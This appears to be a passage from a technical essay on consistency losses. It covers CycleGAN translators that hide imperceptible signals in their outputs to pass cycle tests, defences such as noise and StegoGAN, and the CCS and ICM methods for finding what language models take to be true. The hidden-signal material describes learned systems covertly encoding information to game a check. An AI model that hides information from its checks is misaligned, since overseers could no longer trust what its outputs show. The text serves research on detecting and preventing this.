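In the cycle test, G is trained to minimise | F(G(x)) − x |, which has the same form, with x as the target photograph and G(x) as the adjusted map. G is therefore in effect trained to attack F. Training also adjusts F to lower the same loss. Chu and colleagues found that the change needed to produce a chosen photograph became smaller as training went on, so F was becoming easier to attack. The colour reader and the decorating editor could cooperate in the same way when trained together.

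The discriminator for maps should in principle catch the pattern, because real maps don't contain it. The rearranged digits, by contrast, would pass even an ideal discriminator. But a trained discriminator can miss a faint signal, and Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019) suggest in *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs* that the task is particularly hard because the discriminator never receives a real and a generated picture of the same scene.

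They also show that the hidden pattern, even if nobody can see it, can let a wrong translation pass the cycle test, which is meant to reward translations that preserve a picture's content. In one example, a CycleGAN translated video game frames into label maps and labelled a car as a building and a tree. The translation back still restored the car perfectly.

Chu and colleagues take this as a wider warning that a loss that feeds one network's output into another may behave unexpectedly, because one network can exploit the other's susceptibility to adversarial examples. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by learned systems and argues that failures of this kind persist in large generative models.

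### Why there is so much to hide

Chu and colleagues attribute the problem to the difference in information between the two sets. The same problem arises with the editor that paints every blue shape in exactly hue 170.

A picture has room for a lot of hidden data. A colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 colour values. If a translator could set each value to either of two neighbouring levels, it could store one bit per value, or about 24 kilobytes in total, with no visible effect.

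Unequal information may not be the only reason translators hide signals in their output. Bashkirova and colleagues also trained CycleGAN to turn pictures of one computer-generated actor into pictures of another in the same pose, with the same lighting and background. Each picture has exactly one correct counterpart, so the network shouldn't need a hidden signal. But its reconstructions were much more sensitive to faint noise than they were with the team's two defences, which suggests that it was using one anyway. A fine pattern may be easier to learn than the correct translation.

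### Drowning the signal in noise

The simplest defence is to damage the translated picture slightly before translating it back. Bashkirova and colleagues changed the first half of the cycle test to

E_x | F(G(x) + noise) − x |,

with faint random noise at about the strength of the hidden signal. Their other defence is a "guess" discriminator, which receives an original picture and its reconstruction in random order and has to guess which is the reconstruction. The translators learn to fool it. This gives the discriminator a real and a generated picture of the same scene, although it never receives the intermediate picture that contains the hidden signal. The table gives the results for the two actors, with lower numbers better in both columns.

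| Training | Translation error | Sensitivity to noise |
|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 32.5 | 6.5 |
| With added noise | 22.2 | 1.1 |
| With guess discriminator | 23.6 | 2.4 |

Adding noise reduced the translation error by about a third. This supports Chu and colleagues' suggestion that a network unable to hide information might learn a more meaningful translation.

To check directly for hidden signals in the label maps generated for the video game, Bashkirova and colleagues replaced each pixel with the nearest colour that real label maps use, which removes any faint pattern. They then translated the result back. The model with the guess discriminator depended more on the visible labels than the original CycleGAN did, but its label maps still contained hidden information about road markings.

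Noise limits the size of a hidden message but doesn't rule one out. By Shannon's formula for a noisy channel, noise as strong as the signal still allows up to half a bit per colour value, or about 12 kilobytes in a picture of the same size. A network is unlikely to learn a code that efficient, but it could also make the pattern stronger. The cycle test still rewards a stronger pattern as long as passing requires details that a map can't contain without a hidden message.

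Another option is to relax the round-trip test. Bashkirova and colleagues report much better pictures when they gave less weight to reconstructing images from the set with more information, and some researchers leave out that half of the test. Neither relaxing the test nor adding noise helps against a flip or a rearrangement of digits. A flipped picture is still legible after a little noise, so the return translator can flip it back.

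### A separate place for the lost information

A designer can give the translator a separate place to store the lost details instead of preventing it from storing them. Chu and colleagues proposed adding a fourth channel to the map, alongside red, green and blue, so that the translator would not need to hide anything in the visible colours, but they left this for future work.

Fan and colleagues built something similar for their "blue-circleness" score. They first give the shape's hue a colour score from 0 for red to 1 for blue. For a circle, blue-circleness is the colour score plus 0.6, up to a maximum of 1. For a square, it is the colour score, kept between 0.2 and 0.8. For a triangle, it is the colour score minus 0.6, with a minimum of 0, so every red or green triangle scores 0. The only shapes that score 0.4 are squares with a colour score of exactly 0.4 and triangles that are fully blue.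 If an editor raises a red triangle and a green triangle to 0.4 by turning both blue, the new pictures no longer show which triangle was red and which was green.

Their modified editor takes a third input, a scratchpad of eight numbers, and returns an updated scratchpad with the edited picture. When the next edit restores the old score, the editor can use the scratchpad to recover the details that the picture lost. None of the tests checks the scratchpad, so the editor may store anything there. In their example edits, the shape kept its position and size.

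But an unexamined scratchpad again allows a fault that Undoability had ruled out. An editor could replace each shape with a stock one whenever the score changes, write a full description of the original in the scratchpad, and use it to rebuild the original later. Such an editor would pass PutGet, GetPut, Undoability and PutPut. The scratchpad would be large enough in principle, since eight quantities describe one of these pictures completely: shape, hue, saturation, brightness, width, height and the two coordinates of its position. The tests did not rule this out, but the example edits show that the trained editor did not do it.

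*StegoGAN* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) deals with pairs of image sets in which one contains something the other lacks, such as place names, which appear on maps but not in aerial photographs. When translating a map into a photograph, the network gives each part of its internal code a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to have no counterpart in photographs. Only the parts with a counterpart go into the photograph. The rest goes directly to the translator that rebuilds the map, and a penalty limits how much is sent this way. Faint noise added to the photograph destroys any hidden signal.

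The bypass also addresses the opposite fault, in which a translator adds things that aren't in the source image so that its output passes the discriminator, as when CycleGAN added tumours to scans of healthy brains. During training, the bypass gives the translator from photographs to maps the place names from a real map, so it doesn't have to generate them. After training, the translator runs without the bypass. Wu and colleagues tested this on French maps with place names, and on brain scans where the source images were all healthy and 60% of the target images had tumours. The test images contained no place names or tumours, so the translator must have added any that appeared in the output.

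| Measure | CycleGAN | Best of four other methods | StegoGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maps: pixel error | 27.0 | 30.5 | 22.5 |
| Maps: pixels very close to the correct colour | 15.1% | 54.5% | 66.1% |
| Scans: pixel error | 39.9 | 39.8 | 36.3 |
| Scans: false tumour pixels per 10,000 | 21.9 | 15.1 | 1.1 |

The penalty on the bypass was essential, because without it a trained network showed the risk of an unexamined scratchpad. In a separate experiment with Google maps, removing the penalty raised a standard measure of the distance between the outputs and real maps from 77 to 271 (lower is better). Wu and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the network can send everything through the bypass, whether or not it has a counterpart, and the translator from photographs to maps then learns little.

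The strength of the penalty is a matter of judgement. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that "no counterpart" is subjective, since any two sets of pictures differ in everything when compared in enough detail. Networks that sorted features at an early stage of processing also sent rivers and main roads through the bypass, although both are visible from the air. With the settings chosen for the main results, the bypass picked up 81% of the place-name pixels on the French maps, but only 26% of the pixels it picked up belonged to place names.

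## What singles out the intended edit among those that pass?

Every training run ends with a single editor, although neither the equations nor a discriminator determines which one. Fan and colleagues trained editors for coloured shapes, handwritten digits and smiles, and the pictures look right. The colour editor changes only a shape's colour. The digit editor redraws six handwritten examples as each of the ten digits and keeps the weight, slant and angularity of the strokes. The basic tests would also permit it to reverse the slant at every change of digit, but that would be visible in these pictures.

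The evidence is mostly visual. Fan and colleagues chose the six examples for their contrasting styles, though they say edits across the whole dataset were about as accurate. They don't report how often an edit changed something it should have kept. All these runs used PutPut as well as the basic tests.

They took one measurement with the digits. They trained a reader from labels, then an editor against that reader, then a new reader against that editor, and so on in a chain. A second chain replaced the editor with a variational autoencoder, a network that generates new pictures, here with labels. Over 20 repetitions, the readers in both chains lost accuracy at about the same rate. So the editor's digits were recognisable enough to train a new reader, but this measurement wouldn't detect a side effect that doesn't affect the readers' accuracy, such as a reversed slant.

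### Copying the input

Training was less successful with text, where the editor of film reviews often returned its input unchanged. Copying the input fails only the PutGet test, and it passes even that half the time if the designer requests both sentiments equally often, because half the requests then match the review's existing sentiment.

The editor probably has trouble learning to do more than copy because small changes don't help at first. Altering a few words raises the Undoability loss until the editor also learns to restore them, and the reader may not change its answer until the editor alters many more. Fan and colleagues point out that variational autoencoders have a similar problem with text and video.

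In a second text experiment, Fan and colleagues took a model that could already rewrite Yelp reviews and trained it for one more pass through the data on PutGet, GetPut and Undoability alone, with weights of 5, 20 and 20. The model didn't collapse to copying, even though the weights favoured preserving the text. A separate classifier found the requested sentiment in 84.1% of its rewrites, compared with 84.6% before the extra training. The two experiments differ in other ways, but the starting point may matter as much as the tests. The same classifier found the requested sentiment in only 67.6% of rewrites by people, so a higher score doesn't mean a better edit.

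### The simplest mapping

Training may also favour the intended edit because it is simpler than its rivals. In *The Role of Minimal Complexity Functions in Unsupervised Learning of Semantic Mappings*, Galanti, Wolf and Benaim (2017) offer this as the reason that translators such as CycleGAN work without matched pairs. One of their examples is a translator that turns pictures of handbags into pictures of shoes in a similar style. It could instead swap patterns, turning striped bags into checkerboard shoes and checkerboard bags into striped shoes. Both patterns would still appear among the shoes, and translating back would restore every bag, yet the trained translator keeps the style.

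They hypothesize that the intended mapping is close to the least complex one that produces the target distribution. They measure a function's complexity by depth, which is the smallest number of nonlinear steps needed to compute it with a network that alternates linear maps with a fixed nonlinear step. They suggest that researchers tend to choose networks just large enough to produce convincing pictures, which leaves no capacity for shuffling the pictures.

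If so, a small enough network should find the right mapping with a discriminator and no cycle test. A network that is too deep should do worse, whereas in ordinary supervised learning extra depth does much less harm. Galanti and colleagues report that their experiments support these predictions. To get sharp pictures from a deep network without losing the right correspondence, they propose training a small network first, then training a large one with a penalty for departing from the small one.

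Benaim, Galanti and Wolf (2017), in *Estimating the Success of Unsupervised Image to Image Translation*, give a simple example. The source points (t, t) lie on a diagonal line, with t spread evenly between −1 and 1. The target points are spread evenly along an L whose arms run from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and from (0, 0) to (0, 1). Infinitely many mappings turn one distribution into the other. For example, we could cut the diagonal into short pieces and lay them along the L in any order.

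Now restrict the translator to a single layer of two units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the two coordinates and replaces a negative result with zero. At the point (t, t), the units therefore return

( max(0, pt), max(0, qt) ),

where p is the sum of the first unit's two weights and q is the sum of the second's. If p and q have the same sign, half of the diagonal lands on the corner of the L and the other half misses the L altogether. If either is zero, one arm stays empty. They must therefore have opposite signs, and because each arm has length 1, both must have size 1. That leaves two mappings:

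| Source point | p = 1, q = −1 | p = −1, q = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.6) | (0.6, 0) | (0, 0.6) |
| (−0.3, −0.3) | (0, 0.3) | (0.3, 0) |

Benaim and colleagues regard these two as more meaningful than any other mapping. But the second is the first applied after a flip that swaps t with −t, so the restriction removes all the shuffles but not the flip. Galanti and colleagues obtain the same result for two parallel line segments, where the two remaining mappings send x to x and x to 1 − x.

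### Why a simple flip survives

Flipping pictures can add nothing to a network's complexity as measured by depth, because a flip only rearranges pixels, which is a linear map. If the network's last step is the linear map W, replacing W with PW, where P is the rearrangement, flips every output and leaves the depth unchanged. A preference for shallower networks therefore doesn't favor a translator that keeps pictures upright over one that flips them all.

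GetPut helps somewhat, because it allows a flip only when the colour changes. An editor that flips must therefore compare the old and new colours first, which may be harder for a small network than never flipping.

Galanti and colleagues also prove that the number of minimal mappings is limited by the number of distribution-preserving maps up to twice as deep, because any two minimal mappings differ by one of these maps. They expect few such maps in natural data, where near-perfect symmetries are rare, and they describe the ambiguities that symmetry does cause as well understood. Computer-generated shapes placed evenly around a picture have such a symmetry by construction.

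A designer can also search for rivals by training. Benaim and colleagues take a finished translator G₁ and train a second one, G₂, that must fool the discriminator and differ from G₁ as much as possible. Their bound is

error of G₁ ≤ (largest difference between G₁ and any passing G₂) + ε,

where ε is the distance from the intended mapping to the nearest passing translator. The bound follows from the triangle inequality. If the intended mapping itself passes, it is one of the candidates for G₂, so it can't be further from G₁ than the most different candidate.

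In the L-shaped example, the search would find the other mapping. The two outputs for a given t differ by |t| in each coordinate, so their total difference is 2|t|, which averages 1. This bound of 1 equals the error of G₁ if the other mapping was the intended one. A large bound shows that a very different translator also passes, but someone still has to decide which is right.

### An editor that can only add a vector

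Designers can restrict the form of the network as well as its size. For the colour and smile editors, Fan and colleagues used

put(d, a) = dec( enc(d) + v_a ),

where the encoder enc turns the picture into its code (a list of numbers), the decoder dec turns the code back into a picture, and v_a is the vector for the requested value. A further test requires the decoder to recover the original picture from an unchanged code. They found that this restriction made training more stable. The digit editor had no such restriction and still gave good-looking results.

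A step that adds the same vector to every code cannot treat wide and narrow shapes differently, so any change that depends on the picture must come from the encoder and the decoder. With an idealised decoder, this restriction would not exclude any edits, because the decoder could turn each code into any picture as long as every combination of picture and request produced a different code. The restriction therefore works only if the decoder has limited capacity and treats similar codes alike.

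Suppose v_blue masks everything in the code that identifies the old colour. The decoder then has no separate record of whether the shape was red or green, so the editor can't choose a different flip for each pair of colours. PutPut also rules this out. But the encoder could still record orientation in reverse for blue shapes alone, which gives the familiar editor that turns shapes upside down when it makes them blue. This code is more complicated than one that records orientation the same way for every colour, which is probably why the trained editor didn't use it.

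Adding a vector also lets a user request values between the trained ones. The colour editor produced orange and cyan shapes after training only on red, green and blue ones, and the smile editor produced partial smiles from labels that recorded only whether the person was smiling. These in-between pictures are a good place to look for a hidden flip, because an editor that turns blue shapes upside down has to turn them over somewhere between red and blue.

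### Matching several subgroups at once

Another approach gives the learner more information about the data. Shrestha and Fu (2025), in *Diversified Flow Matching with Translation Identifiability*, build on a method they published a year earlier, in which each picture has a label that translation shouldn't change. When translating photographs of faces into cartoons, for example, the label can be gender. A single translator must then turn photographs of men into the distribution of male cartoons and photographs of women into the distribution of female ones.

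They prove that only the intended translator matches every subgroup if the subgroups are diverse enough. Diverse enough means that for any two separate regions of the source data, at least one subgroup gives the regions different probabilities. If a wrong translator also matched every subgroup, it would differ from the right one by a map that preserves every subgroup's distribution. That map would move some small region to a separate one, and the two regions would have to be equally likely in every subgroup, which contradicts the condition.

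For the flip, the condition requires subgroups that differ in what the flip changes. If shapes are equally common at every height in one subgroup but more common near the top in another, flipping the picture preserves the first distribution but not the second. If shapes are equally common at every height in both subgroups, the flip preserves both distributions. Similarly, if light falls from the left as often as from the right in photographs of both men and women, gender labels don't prevent a translator from swapping left and right lighting. Shrestha and Fu say that small violations of the condition do little harm.

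The original method used a discriminator for each subgroup, which can make training unstable. The 2025 version uses flow matching, in which a network learns the velocity that gradually moves each source point to the target. Flow matching usually trains on straight paths between source and target points. Where the paths of two subgroups cross, the network averages their directions, and points can end up in the wrong subgroup. Shrestha and Fu therefore first learn curved paths that keep the subgroups apart.

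They tested this on two clusters of points, each forming a subgroup, where the intended translation sends every x to −x. This moves each cluster to the opposite side and reverses it about its own centre. The table gives the average distance between the translated points and their correct positions. Both methods use the subgroup labels.

| Setting | Straight paths | Learned paths | Clusters moved but not reversed (calculated) |
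|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 9.95 | 2.42 | 2.51 |
| Three dimensions | 10.12 | 3.20 | 3.19 |

The remaining error may arise because the translator slides each cluster to the right place without reversing it. The last column gives the error this would produce. A point at offset z from its cluster's centre should end up at offset −z but would stay at z, so its error would be 2|z|. For clusters with unit variance, this averages 2.51 in two dimensions and 3.19 in three, close to what Shrestha and Fu measured. The method therefore seems to have matched both subgroups but learned the wrong translation within each.

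The diversity condition fails in this experiment because two regions that mirror each other across the line through both centres are equally likely within each subgroup. The results are therefore consistent with the theorem, and they show that matching subgroups can leave a hidden reversal in place.

In a test with 5,000 photographs of faces and 4,084 cartoon faces, gender labels reduced a measure of the difference in content between each photograph and its cartoon from 0.66 to 0.60 for flow matching with straight paths. Learned paths scored 0.59 and the earlier method with discriminators scored 0.58, but scores varied by about 0.05 from picture to picture, so these differences are small by comparison.

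### A single anchor pair

Labelling every picture can be expensive, and some data have no suitable label. In *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment*, Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues (2026) replace the labels with an anchor pair, which is one source item and its correct translation. They prove that one pair is enough to identify the intended translator if that translator has a certain sparse structure.

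The sparsity assumption requires that, for each input number, some group of output numbers all depend on it and have no other input in common. Rotating a picture by 90 degrees satisfies this, because each output pixel copies a single input pixel. Recolouring a red shape blue can satisfy it too, since turning the hue by two-thirds of the colour circle only reorders the red, green and blue channels. The learner searches for a reversible translator that matches the target distribution, reproduces the anchor and has as few dependencies between input and output numbers as possible.

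The proof has three steps:

1. **Sparsity.** By an earlier theorem, which also needs a technical condition on the data, the sparsest translator is correct except that it may have permuted the input numbers and put each one through its own reversible function.
2. **Distribution matching.** Each of these functions must turn the distribution of one input number into that of another, and at most two smooth functions do so, one increasing and one decreasing. With D input numbers, at most 2^D × D! candidates remain. For three numbers, that is 8 × 6 = 48.
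3. **The anchor.** Every wrong candidate sends almost all source items to the wrong place, so a randomly chosen anchor rules out all of them with probability one.

The reflection x → 2μ − x shows how the last two steps work. Suppose that one input number follows a normal distribution with mean μ = 100. Reflecting it about the mean preserves the distribution, so distribution matching can't exclude a translator that reflects its input first. But an anchor with any source value other than 100 can, because the reflection moves that value, for example from 120 to 80. For any other continuous distribution, the same argument applies to percentiles. The only smooth map that preserves the distribution, apart from "do nothing", swaps each percentile p with 100 − p, such as the 10th with the 90th, and leaves only the median in place.

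A vertical flip is one of the permutations in step 1. It adds no dependencies, so sparsity can't exclude it, but the anchor can. The theorem assumes that the data fill an open region of the space of possible pictures, but pictures of shapes on a black background don't. A random anchor could therefore fail by chance. If vertical positions are whole numbers from 5 to 27, about one ellipse or rectangle in 23 lies exactly halfway up the picture, where flipping changes nothing.

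### What the anchors achieved

Shrestha and colleagues first translated handwritten digits into the same digits rotated by 90 degrees. They measured the pixel error with and without each part of their method, using one anchor:

| Training | Translation error |
|---|---|
| Distribution matching alone | 0.50 |
| With sparsity | 0.63 |
| With the anchor | 0.65 |
| With sparsity and the anchor | 0.20 |

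The anchor didn't help by itself. A flexible network can reproduce one pair correctly and translate everything else differently, so it needs the sparsity penalty to translate other pictures the way the anchor pair shows. For comparison, CycleGAN had an error of 0.60, and the earlier subgroup method, which needs a label for every digit, had 0.35.

They also repeated the experiment with five different anchors, but trained for 20,000 steps instead of 50,000. The average error was 0.37, with a standard deviation of 0.09. They conclude that the choice of anchor matters little. The shorter training makes 0.37 hard to compare with 0.20, but 0.37 is still well below CycleGAN's error.

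A harder task was to turn outline drawings of shoes into photographs rotated by 90 degrees. Here the error is a measure of how different two pictures look, calculated with a pretrained vision network:

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 0.65 |
| ZeroDIM, the best method without subgroups or anchors | 0.38 |
| 1 anchor | 0.40 |
| 2 anchors | 0.39 |
| 5 anchors | 0.38 |
| 10 anchors | 0.32 |
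| Subgroup method, with every shoe labelled by type | 0.29 |

With one anchor, the method did far better than CycleGAN but no better than ZeroDIM, and it came close to the method that used labels only with ten anchors. Shrestha and colleagues suggest that real pictures satisfy the sparsity assumption only approximately and that training doesn't find the exact optimum. Their theorem also requires the anchor to be exactly right, and they leave noisy anchors for later work.

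They also tried the method in biology, where measuring a cell destroys it, so it is hard to get two kinds of measurement from the same cell. With 1,534 lung cancer cells for training, one matched pair again helped appreciably only when combined with the sparsity penalty.

### How many anchors rule out the flip

For an editor with several attribute values, the earlier conditions on the extra changes g_ab determine how many anchors are needed, though none of these papers includes the derivation. Suppose as before that the only possible extra change is a flip, and that for each pair of values a and b, the editor either flips every picture it changes from a to b or flips none of them.

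One possible anchor is a red triangle near the top of the picture, paired with the same triangle correctly recoloured blue. An editor that reproduces this pair can't flip the picture when it changes red to blue or blue to red. The pair also rules out copying and decorations for this edit, because the loss compares every pixel with a correct answer instead of relying on the reader. The anchor must use a picture that the flip would visibly change, so an ellipse in the exact centre would be useless.

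Without PutPut, the editor's choice for one pair of colours doesn't constrain its choice for another, so the designer needs an anchor for each of the k(k − 1)/2 pairs. With PutPut, k − 1 anchors are enough, one from red to each other colour. They show that each h_a, the extra change made when going from red to a, does nothing. The extra changes between other pairs of colours are combinations of these, so they do nothing either.

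| Attribute values | Anchors needed without PutPut | Anchors needed with PutPut |
|---|---|---|
| 2 colours | 1 | 1 |
| 3 colours | 3 | 2 |
| 10 digits | 45 | 9 |

The anchors needn't all start from the same value, but they must link all the values together. For the digits, a chain from 0 to 1, 1 to 2 and so on up to 9 works just as well. If no anchor connects the digits 0 to 4 with the digits 5 to 9, an editor can reverse the slant whenever it changes a digit from one group to the other and still pass PutPut. With k values, fewer than k − 1 anchors always leave such a gap.

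If the editor can decide separately for each of the 23 possible widths whether to flip, each anchor determines that choice for only one width. Three colours then require 69 anchors without PutPut and 46 with it. An editor with no restrictions could reproduce every anchor and flip all the other pictures. Sparsity helps here because an editor that flips only some widths needs output pixels that depend on enough of the picture to reveal the width. An editor that flips every width doesn't need such pixels, but a single anchor is enough to detect it.

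## Can consistency tests find what a language model takes to be true?

An anchor pair needs someone who knows the correct output, and for some questions nobody does. A language model's own answers are an unreliable substitute. A model trained to imitate human writing may repeat common misconceptions, and one trained on human ratings may make errors that the raters can't detect. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, instead searched inside the model for a representation of whether a statement is true, using tests that need no labels. A network may have such a representation even when its output is false, because knowing what is true helps with many tasks.

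### A probe with two tests

Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each yes-no question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The language model processes both texts, and CCS records its activations, the numbers that the network computes at a chosen layer. The language model itself doesn't change. The learner is a probe, a very small classifier that converts the activations φ into a probability that the text is true:

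p = σ(θ·φ + b).

Here θ is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If p⁺ is the probability for the "Yes" version and p⁻ the probability for the "No" version, the loss for one question is

[ p⁺ − (1 − p⁻) ]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by assigning 0.5 to every statement. The confidence loss, min(p⁺, p⁻)², penalises this because it is small only if at least one of the two probabilities is near zero. The confidence loss would also be small for a probe that assigned every statement a probability near zero, but the consistency loss rules that out.

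| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A probe could also pass by detecting whether the text ends in "Yes". To prevent this, Burns and colleagues normalise the activations before training by subtracting the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation and the average "No" activation from every "No" activation. The raw score θ·φ + b then averages exactly b over each set, so no probe can score all of one set positive and all of the other negative.

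CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, averaged over five models and ten datasets. The models' own answers, adjusted so that both options were chosen equally often, were correct 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained on the correct labels reached 83.7%. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's went from 82.1% to 83.8%. They caution that correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the model, so the added text may have lowered its accuracy by being unusual rather than by misleading it.

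### Swapping true and false

The last two rows of the table have the same loss, although one probe answers "Yes" and the other "No". Replacing p with 1 − p everywhere turns a probe that is right about every question into one that is wrong about every question, but it doesn't change the loss. For a linear probe, this only requires reversing the signs of θ and b.

Replacing each probability p with 1 − p leaves the loss exactly the same only if the two probabilities add up to one. The pair 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, but the flipped pair, 0.1 and 0.8, has a loss of 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, because the confidence loss rewards probabilities near 0 and ignores those near 1. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) treats this as a quirk and corrects it by taking the minimum over p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. Both pairs then have a loss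 of 0.02.

Burns and colleagues chose each probe's sign by scoring it both ways on the test set and reporting the higher accuracy. This uses the labels, though only to make that one choice. A question with a known answer could set the sign instead, but a probe that is right 71% of the time would get a randomly chosen question wrong 29% of the time, so a designer would want to use several.

They also suggest using conjunctions to determine, without labels, which of the probe's two groups is the true one. Conjunctions can do this because swapping true and false preserves the rules for negation but not the rules for "and". Suppose the probe puts two statements in opposite groups. If the groups really are the true and the false statements, one of the two statements is false, so "both are true" must also be false. Whichever group the probe assigns that combined statement to is therefore the false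 one.

### Anything that splits the pairs

Fixing the sign leaves a larger problem, which is that a probe can pass the test without tracking truth at all. Let h be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, and let the probe return p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The probabilities add up to one and one of them is zero, so both losses are zero. Farquhar and colleagues state this as their first theorem. The rule could be a list of coin tosses, and for 600 training questions there are 2^600 possible rules.

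The second theorem covers probes that are less than certain. For any probe and any rule g, we can swap p with 1 − p on exactly the questions where the probe's answer differs from g's. The new probe gives the same answers as g, and every term of the corrected loss stays the same. This swap is the counterpart of the image editor that flips shapes of some widths and not others.

Both theorems describe which rules the loss permits. A linear probe can't represent all of them, and normalisation excludes a few more, such as "always Yes". The rule that training finds among the rest depends on the prompt, the model and the optimiser. Farquhar and colleagues know of no principled reason why that rule should match the truth.

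The confidence loss doesn't help much here. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) points out that a linear probe's confidence depends only on the size of its weights. Multiplying them by ten pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1 without changing the probe's direction in the activations. A probability of 0.9 is therefore weak evidence that the language model is 90% sure of anything. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) changed the loss and got better accuracy from probes whose probabilities clustered around 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues take this as a further reason to doubt that these numbers are probabilities.

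### Bananas, sheds and Alice

To find out which rules probes learn in practice, Farquhar and colleagues trained CCS probes from 50 random starting points in each setting. They compared these probes with two standard methods that don't use consistency. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the differences between paired activations vary most, and k-means sorts those differences into two clusters.

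In the first experiment, the language model Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, processed two versions of each film review, one followed by "positive" and the other by "negative". The researchers added "Banana" to both versions of half the reviews and "Shed" to both versions of the rest. A probe can pass the consistency test by accepting "positive" when the text ends in "Shed" and "negative" when it ends in "Banana". A probe that only detected "Shed" would fail, because both versions of a review end in the same word.

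All three methods identified the sentiment of the reviews well without the extra words, but accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance, when the words were added. PCA and k-means then mostly sorted the reviews by the inserted word, and many of the CCS probes did so with 100% accuracy. Adding the words had less effect on a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, and PCA and k-means still found the right answer on a topic-classification task.

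Real data are unlikely to contain stray words like "banana", so the second experiment inserted an opinion instead. The researchers described Alice in the prompt as an expert whom everyone copies, and randomly chose whether she thought the review was positive or negative. The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. One mention of her opinion was enough to produce this result in Chinchilla, and the researchers used five for the instruction-tuned model. They acknowledge that the probe might only detect whether the last "positive" or "negative" matches the earlier one, rather than represent an opinion.

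A third experiment ruled out that explanation by never giving Alice's opinion on the final question. The task was to choose the topic of a text, and the prompt showed Alice answering correctly except when the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for companies, while they did relatively well on other topics. PCA and k-means still had high accuracy on companies.

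Burns and colleagues trained ten probes and kept the one with the lowest loss, whereas Farquhar and colleagues report every probe, so these proportions don't directly measure how often the original procedure would fail. Keeping the lowest-loss probe would help only if probes that track truth had lower loss than probes that track the distraction. The correct answers could still be recovered from the activations, since a classifier trained on labels worked well in all these experiments.

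### Is truth unusually prominent?

Burns and colleagues argued that truth should account for much of the difference between the activations for the two versions of a question, because the versions are nearly identical except that one is true and the other false. As evidence, they reported that PCA reached 70.1% accuracy, almost as high as CCS, and that CCS sometimes worked after training on a single contrast pair. Probes trained on Amazon reviews also worked on unrelated tasks, averaging 71.8% accuracy.

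This is decent evidence that truth is prominent in those datasets. But PCA doesn't use consistency, so its success also suggests that the consistency test contributed little to CCS's accuracy. Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and PCA agreed more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would.

If prominence is what matters, a designer might choose a prompt that makes truth more prominent. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Adding instructions to read each question literally and avoid myths improved Chinchilla's results on it, especially with PCA and k-means. The effect was less systematic in other models, and without labels a designer can't tell which prompt worked best.

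*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to remove the distractions by sorting the contrast pairs into clusters and normalising each cluster separately. If the clusters separate the "Banana" reviews from the "Shed" reviews, the "positive" and "negative" versions within each group have the same average score, so a probe can no longer accept "negative" for every "Banana" review. The method depends on finding the right clusters, and if every correct answer in a cluster is "Yes", it also removes the information about which answers are true.

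A third reply is that several features will pass, but few enough that people could list them and pick out the model's knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, because representing superstitions and the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict internet text. Any of these sets of beliefs may be about as consistent as the truth, so adding tests such as conjunction wouldn't necessarily exclude them. Picking between them is also hardest on the questions where it matters most, which are those people can't check, because the truth and the opinion of well-informed people usually agree on the questions they can check.

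### Labels that predict one another

Researchers have continued to build on CCS, for example in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025). Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, took a different approach called internal coherence maximisation (ICM). ICM searches for a complete set of true/false labels for a dataset, and then fine-tunes the model on them. It scores each candidate set D by

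U(D) = α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labels) − (number of contradictions),

where yᵢ is the label of example xᵢ, P is the probability that the pretrained model gives to that label when its prompt contains the other labelled examples, and α sets the balance. The sum measures mutual predictability, which is high when the labels all seem to follow one concept.

Mutual predictability has its own degenerate solution, in which every example gets the same label. The count of contradictions penalises this because, for example, "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" can't both be true. Without this penalty, the search nearly always gave every example the same label on a task comparing a chatbot's answers, but rarely did so on TruthfulQA.

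ICM also has a way to choose between a labelling and its opposite. An example from Wen and colleagues includes the claim "honesty is more harmless than lying" and its reverse. Labelling the first true and the second false is as consistent as the opposite choice, but a pretrained model assigns it a higher probability because it has learned what "harmless" and "true" mean. The CCS loss doesn't connect the probe's output to the word "true". ICM's search begins with eight random labels, and even when the researchers made all eight wrong, accuracy dropped only moderately.

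| Task | CCS | ICM | Fine-tuning on supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to maths problems (GSM8K) | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Judging answers to TruthfulQA | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Choosing the better chatbot answer (Alpaca) | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

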